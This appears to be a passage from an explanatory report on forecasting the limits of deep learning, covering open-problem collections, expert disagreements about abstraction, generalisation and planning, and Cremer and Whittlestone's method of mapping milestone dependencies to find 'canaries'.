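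A limitation's share of papers can fall without models having overcome it. The number of preprints that passed the keyword filter nearly quintupled between 2022 and 2024, and the number of limitation papers grew even faster, so the number of papers on generalisation almost certainly rose while its share fell. The shares are also weak evidence of which limitations matter most. Catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to continual learning, stayed below 5% in both sets of papers, but Leech and colleagues listed continual learning among three things that most AI systems completely lacked. Researchers may write more about reasoning because it is more important, but also because it is easier to test or publish on.

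### Deciding whether a problem is still open

Finding a sentence that calls a problem open is much easier than checking whether the problem is still open. The status labels in the two large mathematics collections reflect different ways of handling this difficulty.

| Status | Yao and colleagues | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 6,162 (50.7%) | 8,313 (59.1%) |
| Unassessed or unknown | 5,591 (46.0%) | 2,489 (17.7%) |
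| Partly solved | 354 (2.9%) | 2,083 (14.8%) |
| Solved | 41 (0.3%) | 1,171 (8.3%) |
| Disputed or withdrawn | 3 (under 0.1%) | not used |

Yao and colleagues labeled the problems in their corpus by what each source claimed on a stated date, without checking each problem's status. "Open" therefore means only that the source called the problem open. They used "unassessed" when the source made no claim about the present, as with old workshop lists. That label covers 3,465 of the 3,470 records from the American Institute of Mathematics. It also covers all 459 records from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), even though that collection tags its research problems as open or solved.

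Son and colleagues' collection has more solved problems partly because they had the Refiner look for solutions. The sources also differ, and Yao and colleagues keep most solved material in a separate catalogue. The figures therefore can't show which collection is labelled more accurately.

Failing to find a solution is weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose researchers have solved 20 out of 100 problems, and a search finds 16 of the solutions. The other 84 problems seem open, but 4 of them, or about 5%, have been solved. If the search finds only 10 solutions, 10 of the remaining 90 problems, or about 11%, are wrongly marked as open. A search may miss a solution that uses different terms, or one whose authors didn't know they had answered someone else's question.

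A problem correctly labelled as open may later be solved. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, about 10% of the problems open when checked would be solved within a year, and 39% within five years. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, answered a question that COLT published in 2012. AdaBoost combines many simple prediction rules and, after adding each one, gives more weight to the training examples that the rule got wrong. The question was whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang constructed a set of 2,500 examples on which they never do, with AI models producing the key arguments. Wang chose the question from SolveAll, a curated collection of open problems in machine learning, partly because it had been open for over a decade.

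The models produced the original construction in about two weeks, but verifying it took over a month more. During that time, a cautious compiler would still have listed the problem as open. Newer problems can change status just as quickly. *VALG* (2026) took nine subproblems from five of COLT's 2026 open-problem papers, and within months an AI system had fully solved two and partly solved the other seven. One of the five papers, by Feldman, Kamath and Srebro, is about deep learning and linear models.

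The audit of COLT's open-problem papers can't supply a base rate for how fast researchers solve problems in machine learning theory. Yao and colleagues report that two reviewers audited the 118 papers from 2003 to 2026 and produced 30 records, 14 of them open and 16 partly solved. They don't report what became of the other 88 papers. Researchers may have solved many of those problems, or the records may have failed the audit, which checked whether each record was faithful to its paper. The solved share could therefore be anything from zero to 75% (88 of 118).

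They checked status more strictly for a separate set of 200 mathematics problems, which they use to test AI agents. A solution counts only if it settles the full question, not just a special case. Even so, when they rechecked an earlier version with 90 problems, they found that researchers had since solved four of the problems listed as open. Of the problems listed as newly solved, one already had an older answer in the literature, and the proposed solution to another was wrong.

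Marking a conjecture "solved" also doesn't show whether it was proved or refuted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers on AI-assisted mathematics, labels the two outcomes separately. Of 717 records of named open problems, 329 are "resolved true" and 181 "resolved false", while the rest are partly resolved, open or unclear. If someone refutes a conjecture in 2028, a forecast that it would be settled by 2030 is correct, but a forecast that it would be proved by then is wrong.

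Problems may also be removed from a list without being solved. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a benchmark of open mathematics problems, removed two because its programs for checking solutions were not reliable enough at identifying correct ones, and a third because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. Anyone who counted the missing problems as solved would overestimate progress.

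### Duplicates

Popular problems appear in many documents, often in slightly different words. Son and colleagues removed about a third of their initial 20,835 problems as duplicates, leaving 14,056. They used a language model to turn each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If two problems had a similarity above 0.9, in either the original or the rewritten form, the researchers kept only one.

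They chose this cutoff after inspecting borderline pairs by hand. Different questions from the same paper share so much background text that a lower cutoff would have merged many of them by mistake. But a high cutoff can leave duplicates in the collection, because two mathematicians can state equivalent problems in very different words.

Yao and colleagues kept duplicates to preserve each source's version. Some problems appear in several of their collections, and a single record may contain several questions, so the 12,151 records do not correspond one-to-one with distinct problems.

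There may be no right answer about which limitations of deep learning count as duplicates. Kostikova and colleagues' single-topic method puts privacy under security, while the multi-topic method makes it a separate topic. In the conference papers, the single-topic method also puts problems with images and with languages other than English under reasoning. Automation has not removed this kind of choice, which Cremer also faced with the interview answers.

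### Why deep learning is thinly covered

Of the records that Yao and colleagues collected, 93.4% are from mathematics and 70, or 0.6%, are from machine learning. In Son and colleagues' collection, a single category for machine learning, probability and statistics makes up 4.5% of the problems. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) mined scientific literature for unsolved problems and reviewed later papers to check that each was still open. Their 82 problems are all from mathematics and theoretical physics.

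Part of the reason is that mathematicians have a long tradition of publishing lists of unsolved problems, which gives compilers plenty to collect. Judging by their titles, none of the 62 collections that Yao and colleagues used is devoted to what neural networks fail to do. COLT's 30 records, which are also mathematical questions, may well make up a large part of the 70 in machine learning.

People who compile lists of problems also select ones whose answers they can check. Li and colleagues favoured questions for which a reviewer can inspect the decisive steps of a proof or repeat a calculation. *Formal Conjectures* states its problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The question "Do neural networks understand concepts?" would not pass either test, and neither would many of the limitations that experts named to Cremer, at least until someone replaced them with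 narrower questions.

A forecaster can therefore find thousands of precisely worded problems with some indication of their status, but hardly any concern how trained networks behave in practice. The papers that Kostikova and colleagues collected do cover such behaviour. The labels on these papers show each one's topic and how much it discusses limitations, but not whether later models still have those limitations. To find that out, someone would have to test a current model on each paper's task.

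## What the lists show about agreement and disagreement

Experts can agree that a problem exists and still disagree about whether it stands in the way of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). To find the questions behind such disagreements, Cremer counts an issue as a point of dispute if optimists and pessimists about deep learning use it to support opposite conclusions. For example, abstraction is a point of dispute if one interviewee argues that neural networks have great potential because they form abstractions, and another argues that they have serious limits because they don't. A limitation that only pessimists mention doesn't qualify.

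The rule is likely to miss some disputes. Suppose 12 of 25 interviewees are optimists and 13 are pessimists, and each has a 10% chance of raising a certain issue. The chance that at least one of the 25 raises it is about 93%, but the chance that someone from each camp raises it is only (1 − 0.9¹²) × (1 − 0.9¹³), or about 54%. Cremer describes the five points of dispute from the interviews as a subset of the real ones.

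### Abstraction

An abstract representation captures what different examples have in common. A person who understands "above" can apply it to a lamp over a table and to a bird over a roof. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether current networks form such representations effectively. Optimists credited deep learning's success to networks finding useful representations without built-in human knowledge of the subject. Pessimists counted forming abstract representations among the skills that networks lacked.

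A network can do well on a test without having learned what the test is meant to measure, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Networks are prone to shortcut learning, which means they pick up statistical associations in the training data that sometimes give the right answer for the wrong reason. If most photographs of cows show grass, for example, a network can label them correctly by detecting grass.

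The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), created by the AI researcher François Chollet, tests abstraction with puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Mitchell said in the interviews by Goldblum and colleagues that no AI system came close to people on ARC. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's model o3 scored 3% on a harder version. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that version, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Pessimists can no longer cite these puzzles as something deep learning fails at, but they can still ask whether the model relies on shortcuts, because the score measures only whether its answers are right.

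Some evidence concerns what happens inside networks. In a 2024 update to their paper, Leech and colleagues considered one extreme view refuted, namely that language models learn only superficial correlations and have no stable representations of the world.

### Generalisation

Optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether networks' current ability to generalise is a reason for optimism. Many optimists were impressed that trained networks often do well on test data they have not seen. Pessimists answered that deep learning needs disproportionately more data for each new feature, and counted generalisation among the missing skills.

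Researchers can test how much a model's performance depends on remembering its training data by giving it newly constructed problems. A model that solves 80% of familiar problems but only 48% of new ones has lost 40% of its performance. Leech and colleagues report losses of 20% to 60% on most tasks and use them to estimate how much apparent reasoning is recall. That estimate is too high if the new problems are also harder.

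Simple recall cannot explain some more recent results. AI models supplied the key arguments for Wang's answer to the AdaBoost question, which had been open since 2012, so there was no known solution for them to recall. This favours the optimists, at least in mathematics. In Lenton and colleagues' puzzle experiments, only one of the two methods helped a small model with unfamiliar rules, which suggests that generalisation may depend on the method as much as on the network.

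### Explanatory causal models

Cremer's question about causal models is whether it is necessary, possible and feasible to build compressed, explanatory models of the environment with deep learning. A compressed model accounts for many observations with a few rules. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, illustrates the difference between predicting and explaining with satellite navigation, which has to correct for the effect of gravity on time. A neural network could probably make the corrections, but general relativity also explains how gravity, space and time interact, so it has many other uses, including some that nobody foresaw.

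A standard argument for pessimism is that passive observation often cannot reveal causes. Suppose a recording shows two lamps that are always on or off together. Lamp A may control lamp B, B may control A, or a hidden timer may control both, and all three explanations fit the recording. If someone switches A on by hand while both lamps are off, B lights up only if A controls it. But an optimist can reply that books and papers report many such experiments, so a model can learn the results without running the experiments itself. An optimist can also argue that explanatory models are unnecessary, since accurate predictions may be enough for much economically relevant work.

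The evidence from 2025 is mostly expert opinion. That year, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found significant gaps in causal reasoning. In a chapter on embodied AI (systems that act through a physical body), AAAI (2025) argues that passive systems typically learn correlations, while embodied ones can test and revise causal models. It also acknowledges that a body is not strictly necessary, which is consistent with the optimists' reply.

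### Emergence of planning

Optimists suggested that new skills such as planning might emerge as developers scale up existing methods, while pessimists rarely believed that more data and computing power alone would produce them. Cremer asks whether sufficiently complex environments are enough for deep learning systems to develop hierarchical, long-term reasoning and planning. A hierarchical plan breaks a goal into smaller goals, such as booking a flight as part of organising a conference.

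Leech and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Boaz Barak that helps explain how such a skill could appear suddenly. A difficult task consists of many small ones, and the system has to get all of them right. If a task has 20 steps and a system independently gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Pessimists can use the same arithmetic, because even at 99% per step, a system completes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

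Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, have renewed this dispute. Sceptics point out that these models perform worse on highly complex tasks. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such failures growing pains and cites training methods that reduce the accumulation of errors across steps. It also questions an experiment by Shojaee and colleagues with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, because the models could produce only a limited amount of text. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs require 1,023 moves and 15 require 32,767. A model could run out of space to list the moves even if it could state the correct procedure. But solving the puzzle would not be strong evidence of planning either, since the procedure is well known.

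Research projects are a more realistic test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Before the experiments, 12 of the paper's coauthors predicted what the cause would be if the agents fell short of the highest standard. Seven chose creativity and judgement, and only one chose execution. If the majority was right, agents can already carry out many of the steps in a long project but have trouble deciding which steps are worth taking. Two projects are too few to show how general this is.

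### Learning by intervention

Neural networks already learn by intervention in games and simulations, where they act and learn from the consequences. Cremer's interviewees disagreed about whether deep learning will support such learning in a complex, real environment, and whether it will need to.

AAAI's embodied AI chapter makes a good argument that AI needs embodiment. Text leaves out much of the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, and watching videos does not teach a system how to act. Optimists can hope that realistic simulators will replace most physical practice, or that robots can use knowledge from language models, which researchers have adapted to write plans for robots. The chapter lists both as open questions. It adds that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles so far to building embodied systems that match or exceed human performance.

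Participants in a survey that accompanied the AAAI report were asked whether embodied AI research needs robots or can take place in simulated worlds. Of those who answered, 52% called robotics useful and 20% called it essential. Only 31% of participants answered the questions on embodied AI, and they were probably more interested in robots than the rest.

### Scale or missing insights

The five points of dispute reflect a wider split between people who expected scaling up existing methods to be enough and people who thought essential insights were missing. One optimist in Cremer's interviews allowed for some new ideas on the way to HLMI, but thought "it will be business as usual and it will rely on much more compute". A pessimist said, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere." This interviewee thought deep learning worked well for fairly well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled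 data and computing power, but that many important tasks are not like that.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. The optimist was certain that existing techniques would work given "evolutionary amounts of compute", which is a very generous condition. Pessimists rejected scaling as infeasible or inefficient, which doesn't rule out that it could work in principle. Most interviewees gave some credence to both views but differed in how much.

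Even a curve that both camps accept can support either view. Scaling laws relate a model's error to its size and the data and computation used in training, and Leech and colleagues note that improvements have held over eight orders of magnitude of computation. A simple form is

reducible error = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ,

where *C* is the amount of computation, *a* and *b* are constants estimated from experiments, and the reducible error is the part that more training can remove. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation lowers this error by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. An optimist can point to the steady improvement and a pessimist to the cost. The curve also doesn't indicate which skills a model will have at a given level of error.

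A newer form of the dispute is whether to scale up single models or combine them into larger systems. *Position* (2026) accepts that scaling works but argues that its diminishing returns are a bottleneck, and recommends more work on agentic AI, in which systems pursue goals by taking actions. If such a system reached HLMI using existing models, optimists could call it a success for scaling, and pessimists could say that the missing insight was how to organise the models.

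### Disagreements about words

A forecaster can tell a factual disagreement from a verbal one by asking both sides to predict the result of the same experiment. Suppose two experts both predict that a network will recognise 95% of animals in new photographs from the same source as its training data, but only 60% in drawings. One says that the network generalises well and the other says that it doesn't. Their disagreement is verbal, because the first uses "generalises" in the usual machine learning sense, to mean performance on new data of the same kind, and the second uses it to mean performance on data of a different kind.

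Abstraction raises a similar difficulty. One expert might say that a network has an abstract concept of a dog if part of the network responds to dogs in both photographs and drawings. Another might also require the network to use the concept in reasoning. The meaning of "reasoning" is also unclear. In the AAAI survey, 56.9% of those who answered the questions on reasoning said that it has to involve several steps, 44.7% agreed that it involves a search, and 37.4% required guaranteed correctness.

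Different definitions of the goal can also make forecasts look further apart than they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report with text drafted by language models under human direction and review, gives an example from a large 2023 survey. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second target also depends on whether employers adopt the machines.

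Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions. The 12 coauthors who predicted how the AI research agents would do are a small example. They all had the same description of the system and answered the same question, although they did not know the research topics. Two put the chance of reaching the highest standard at 10% or less, five at 20–30%, four at 40–60%, and one at 95%.

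Clearer definitions also wouldn't settle what HLMI requires. Some pessimists regarded grammar as a missing insight, while optimists thought either that deep learning would achieve it or that intelligence didn't depend on it. A grammar test could support the first optimistic view, but supporting the second would require a system that does the relevant work without mastering grammar.

### Later interviews and surveys

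Unlike Cremer, Goldblum and colleagues published their seven interviewees' answers with the researchers' names attached, so readers can see who disagrees with whom. The questions covered neglected problems, the lack of progress in understanding deep learning, whether networks will ever be interpretable, benchmarks, the future of academic research, and transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

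The respondents disagreed most clearly on the question about understanding deep learning. Wilson, Kyunghyun Cho and Preetum Nakkiran all disputed the premise that there had been no progress, though Nakkiran thought progress had been less formal than many had hoped. Zachary Lipton thought theory had not even caught up with the state of deep learning in 2014.

They also disagreed about interpretability. Mitchell considered it essential for judging whether a system is robust and trustworthy. Cho considered it extremely useful but possibly unnecessary, because doctors prescribe many drugs based on controlled trials without knowing exactly how they work. Nakkiran doubted that people could ever write an explicit program that performs nearly as well as the strongest networks. Part of this disagreement is again about the meaning of the term, which Lipton called "badly overloaded".

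Nobody defended transformers as the final design. Wilson answered, "They are the way forward, and they are limited." Max Welling expected the gains from scaling to level off and researchers to go back to improving model designs. Lipton thought people had somewhat overstated the importance of the transformer design, and suspected that an older type of network might have achieved similar results with a similarly massive effort.

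Goldblum and colleagues planned to interview new people for each edition, so different answers in a later edition could reflect different people rather than changed opinions. Asking some of the same people some of the old questions again would help distinguish these explanations.

In the AAAI survey, a much larger group answered a question about scaling. The question used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to HLMI but has no agreed definition. The Decoder reported that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI. The survey question was broader than LeCun's claim because it covered all current approaches.

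The survey had 475 participants, but the 76% probably applies to a smaller group, because participants chose which themes to answer questions on. About 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those on AI perception vs. reality, and 31% those on embodied AI. If the share for AGI was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered the AGI questions. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, but self-selection could have a larger effect. Two thirds of all participants were mainly affiliated with universities and only 19% with corporate research, so the survey may under-represent the people who do most of the scaling.

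Respondents to AAAI's survey were split on how much of a system would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit symbols and rules, for human-like reasoning. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% put the minimum share at 50% or more, and the other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. The Decoder also described a "strong consensus" on this question, citing the majority of more than 60%.

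People who doubt scaling can also expect advanced AI soon, if they think the missing insights will arrive quickly. The 2047 median that Sarma and colleagues cite is 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey, from only a year before. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters about AI timelines and AI's effects on the United States. A change in those forecasts would not show whether the experts had changed their minds about scaling, because they might just expect new ideas sooner.

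### Whether overlap means consensus

The six capacities that AI Impacts collected from published arguments overlap considerably with Cremer's interview results. The table pairs each capacity with its closest match among the milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone drew from the interviews. The pairings are a matter of judgement.

| AI Impacts' capacity | Closest milestone from the interviews | Related point of dispute |
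|---|---|---|
| Causal models | Causal reasoning | Explanatory causal models |
| Compositionality | Grammar, in part | None |
| Symbolic rules | Variable binding, in part | Abstraction |
| Hierarchical structure | Grammar, in part | Emergence of planning, in part |
| Transfer between tasks | Cross-domain generalisation | Generalisation |
| Common sense | Common sense | None |

Three of the six capacities (causal models, transfer and common sense) closely match milestones. Two of these three also relate to points of dispute, so the overlap shows that experts consider the subjects important, not that they agree deep learning will fail at them.

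Overlap between lists is stronger evidence when the lists are independent. Suppose a compiler has a 60% chance of listing a real obstacle to HLMI and a 20% chance of listing something that is not an obstacle. A forecaster who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that an item is a real obstacle after seeing it on one list, and 90% confident after seeing it on a second, independent list. If the second compiler copied the first, the forecaster's confidence should stay at 75%.

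Cremer's interviews and AI Impacts' reading fall somewhere in between. The compilers used different methods, but the interviewees could have read the same critics. AI Impacts' list relies heavily on Gary Marcus, although for causal models it also cites Judea Pearl and a paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues. These critics also engaged with one another's work. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus wrote that a growing number of scholars had begun to emphasise similar limits, including Lake and Marco Baroni, whose work AI Impacts cites for compositionality.

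Leech and colleagues' paper on ten hard problems gives forecasters almost no independent evidence that experts arrive at the same questions. They reproduce five questions from Cremer, with credit, and add a sixth about whether deep learning will be able to learn from just a few examples. The sixth overlaps with earlier lists too, since Cremer and Whittlestone already had efficient learning as a milestone and AI Impacts' list already included the argument that deep learning needs too much data. Leech and colleagues also call all six questions wide open, which is still useful because it is their own judgement of the literature.

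The AAAI panel is better evidence of agreement. According to The Decoder, its members identified weaknesses in long-term planning, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world, which correspond to three of Cremer's five points. They also named continual learning and a structured memory for past events. The panel is not entirely independent of the earlier lists, since one member, Rodney Brooks, is among the critics AI Impacts cites on common sense. But the panel had 23 other members, and they were writing about systems several years newer than those Cremer's interviewees knew.

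### Using disagreements to choose experiments

Cremer proposed treating the points of dispute as a research agenda. Researchers would first define the contested terms and break each dispute into questions small enough to study. They would then collect predictions from optimists and pessimists and design experiments that could prove either side wrong. For example, Cremer suggested that they find games that a system can win only by planning, and that they measure whether networks form more abstract representations as computing power increases.

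The two sides could also work together, with pessimists setting tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and optimists trying to solve them with deep learning. Pessimists would then have a reason to choose tasks they consider important, and would find it harder to dismiss a success afterwards.

A success should change a pessimist's mind less if a system could easily pass the test without the ability in question. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that deep learning can form the necessary abstractions, and that a system with this ability would pass 90% of the time. A success should raise the pessimist's estimate to 43% if shortcuts would let a system without the ability pass 30% of the time, and to 82% if they would work only 5% of the time.

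The ARC tests come close to Cremer's proposal, because Chollet was also among the scholars Marcus named as emphasising the limits of deep learning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the new test's environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. An optimist and a pessimist who had agreed on the test but not the setup could still disagree about whether the model had passed.

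## Working out which problems depend on which

Some problems on a list may be hard to solve until researchers have solved others. A forecaster who knew which few problems many others depend on could watch those closely instead of tracking every problem equally. In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a procedure for finding these problems, and they developed it further in *Artificial Canaries* the following year. They call a milestone that many others depend on a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of unsafe air.

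### Etzioni's canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already used the word in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, which *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”* reproduces with a critic's comments. Etzioni asked what would alert people that superintelligence was close, and gave four examples:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a learner driver does by deciding to practise parallel parking
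- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, not just read scans
- a voice assistant, such as Alexa, that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni ruled out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level. He also ruled out victories at Go, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem.

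Etzioni expected "ample time" between the death of a canary and human-level AI. The critic replies that an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would already be close to human level, and that Etzioni had only intuition about the order these technologies would arrive in. Today's chatbots can hold substantive conversations on many topics, but Etzioni's list doesn't specify how the canaries relate to one another or to later advances, so it is hard to know what should come next.

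### The three steps

Cremer and Whittlestone first choose the event people want to be warned about, such as HLMI or the automation of half of all jobs, because a canary for one event may not be a canary for another. The procedure then has three steps.

1. The organisers question experts to collect milestones on the way to the event.
2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones. After brief training, they split into groups with varied expertise, and each group draws a map. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely, not that B will necessarily follow.
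3. The experts combine the maps, starting with the arrows that the groups have in common, and settle the rest by discussion and voting. They then pick out as canaries the milestones with significantly more outgoing arrows than the others. What counts as "significantly" is up to them.

The 2021 version lets experts give an arrow a stricter meaning, for instance that progress on A is necessary for progress on B. Cremer and Whittlestone also added a second kind of canary called a bottleneck, which is a single milestone that must be reached before a very important one. A bottleneck may have only one outgoing arrow, so experts could miss it if they used the counting rule alone.

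They expect canaries to exist because abilities often develop in sequence. Musical protolanguage, for example, is thought to have enabled grammar in early humans, and training many-layered networks by gradient descent arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in recognising images, translating text and recognising speech. They would therefore invite developmental psychologists and experts on animal cognition, who know the order in which abilities appear in children and animals, although machines might acquire them in a different order.

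### The arrows around flexible memory

When they tried out the method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, using the milestones from Cremer's interviews. In 2020, two candidate canaries had the most outgoing arrows. One was symbol-like representations, which are abstract, discrete descriptions of an input that keep its features separate. Cremer and Whittlestone think grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on these. The other was flexible memory itself, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. In 2021 they added a third, positing unobservables, which includes recognising how many objects a scene contains or what someone intends. On their map, forming concepts helps a system posit unobservables, which in turn helps it reason about causes.

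The part of the map around flexible memory was published separately, with a reason for each arrow. Flexible memory has one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones.

| Arrow | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Abstract representations → flexible memory | Raw input is too detailed to store efficiently, so the system needs compressed, abstract versions |
| Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To see old data in a new light, the system has to retrieve and alter what it stored |
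| Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | The system has to store, retrieve and modify earlier data as new data arrive |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | Same reason as for dynamic data |
| Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments | When rewards come long after actions, the system has to remember both and keep updating its best guess about what earns rewards |
| Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | To compare abstract representations, the system has to retrieve those of earlier observations |

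In the text of the 2020 paper, flexible memory would also make learning how to learn possible, but the extract has no arrow to learning how to learn. The corresponding sentence in the 2021 paper has reinterpretation instead.

### Calculating with a fuzzy cognitive map

Cremer and Whittlestone recommend fuzzy cognitive maps, a type of dependency map that can also serve as a quantitative model. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives a plain definition. Each node has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight from −1 to 1 for the strength and direction of its effect. All the nodes are updated together, each from its own value and the values of the nodes that point to it. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) gives this standard rule:

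*Aᵢ*(*k* + 1) = *f*(*Aᵢ*(*k*) + Σ *Aⱼ*(*k*) × *wⱼᵢ*).

Here *Aᵢ*(*k*) is the value of node *i* after *k* steps, *wⱼᵢ* is the weight of the arrow from node *j* to node *i*, and the sum runs over all the other nodes. The function *f* keeps the result between 0 and 1. The simplest choice for *f* is clipping, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Cremer and Whittlestone used only positive arrows and assigned no weights, so the weights and starting values below are invented for illustration. Abstract representations start at 0.6 and everything else at 0.

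| Milestone | Weight of incoming arrow | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | none | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flexible memory | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Reinterpretation | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Dynamic data | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Continual learning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brittle environments | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

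In the first step, flexible memory rises to 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The five milestones that depend on it stay at 0, because memory was still at 0 when the step began. In the second step, memory rises to 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the model uses its earlier value of 0.30 to update the five milestones. Reinterpretation, for example, becomes 0 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. Memory is a canary in the model because it rises one step before the milestones that depend on it.

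The model can't predict dates, because a step has no fixed length. Its final values are also uninformative. With only positive arrows and clipping, no value ever falls, so every milestone in the example eventually reaches 1 except abstract representations, which have no incoming arrow. Changing the positive weights would only change how quickly this happens.

Other standard settings give different results. *FCMpy* (2021), which describes a software package for these maps, lists a rule that leaves out a node's own previous value. With that rule and clipping, abstract representations would drop from 0.6 to 0 after one step, because no arrow points to them. The package also offers the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λx)), instead of clipping. If λ is 1 and the node keeps its previous value, a milestone with no progress and no incoming arrows rises from 0 to 0.50, then to 0.62, and settles at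 about 0.66. A forecaster could mistake this rise for predicted progress.

Cremer and Whittlestone neither favour nor rule out quantitative maps of how problems depend on each other. They warn that numbers may give a false sense of certainty on very broad questions, and consider numbers more useful in narrower areas with more evidence.

### Warning signs of election manipulation

The 2021 paper also outlines how the method could warn of language models being used to manipulate voters, though Cremer and Whittlestone did not carry out this study. They suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns, consultancies that specialise in influencing opinion, and government organisations that operate fake accounts. These people know which technical limitations still hold them back. One such limitation might be that voters often leave a conversation when they realise they are talking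 to a bot.

If the interviews identified language as the main obstacle, a second group of experts would map the abilities that a more convincing bot would need. This group would include specialists in language processing, developmental linguistics and evolutionary biology, and would decide by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes and emotions in text, as a possible canary. Regulators could then monitor research on it or restrict access.

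This question is easier to answer than one about HLMI, because the people interviewed would know from experience what limits their work. But sentiment analysis would be a useful canary only if it improved before the bots did. Training a larger language model may improve its sentiment analysis and its conversation at the same time, which would give regulators no warning.

### Disagreements about the map

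Cremer and Whittlestone call their results preliminary because they drew the map without a group of experts. They present it as one of many possible maps, citing a 2011 survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. The trial therefore illustrates what the method might produce but is weak evidence that the map's arrows are right.

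A proper workshop would have 1,122 possible arrows to consider, because each of the 34 milestones from the interviews could point to any of the other 33. Experts' existing disagreements would also affect which arrows they drew. For example, people who expect new skills to emerge with scale might want to add computing power to the map and draw arrows from it to almost every milestone, which would make it the main canary under the counting rule.

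Voting can also produce a map that few of the voters believe. Suppose three groups vote on whether A leads to B and whether B leads to C. Groups 1 and 2 accept the first arrow, and groups 2 and 3 accept the second. Both arrows pass by two votes to one, but only group 2 accepts both. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise that a large and varied group may eventually draw a more robust map but will find it harder to agree on one.

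Even if everyone agrees on the map, counting arrows is flawed because it leaves out how strong each arrow is. With the invented weights above, the five arrows from flexible memory add up to 2.3. A milestone with three arrows of 0.9 each would total 2.7 but rank lower by count. The count also leaves out indirect effects. In the extract, abstract representations have only one outgoing arrow, but if they had started at 0 in the calculation, nothing else would have changed.

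The count also depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones. If Cremer and Whittlestone had merged continual learning with learning from dynamic data, flexible memory would have had four outgoing arrows instead of five. The 2021 map merges some entries. For example, it combines representation, variable binding and disentanglement into one node, which is one of the three canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone mainly reply that the realistic alternatives to an imperfect map are having no map or relying on individual scholars' ad hoc guesses, and they expect those guesses to be wrong more often. Researchers already rely on implicit maps when they choose projects. Drawing the map at least makes their assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them.

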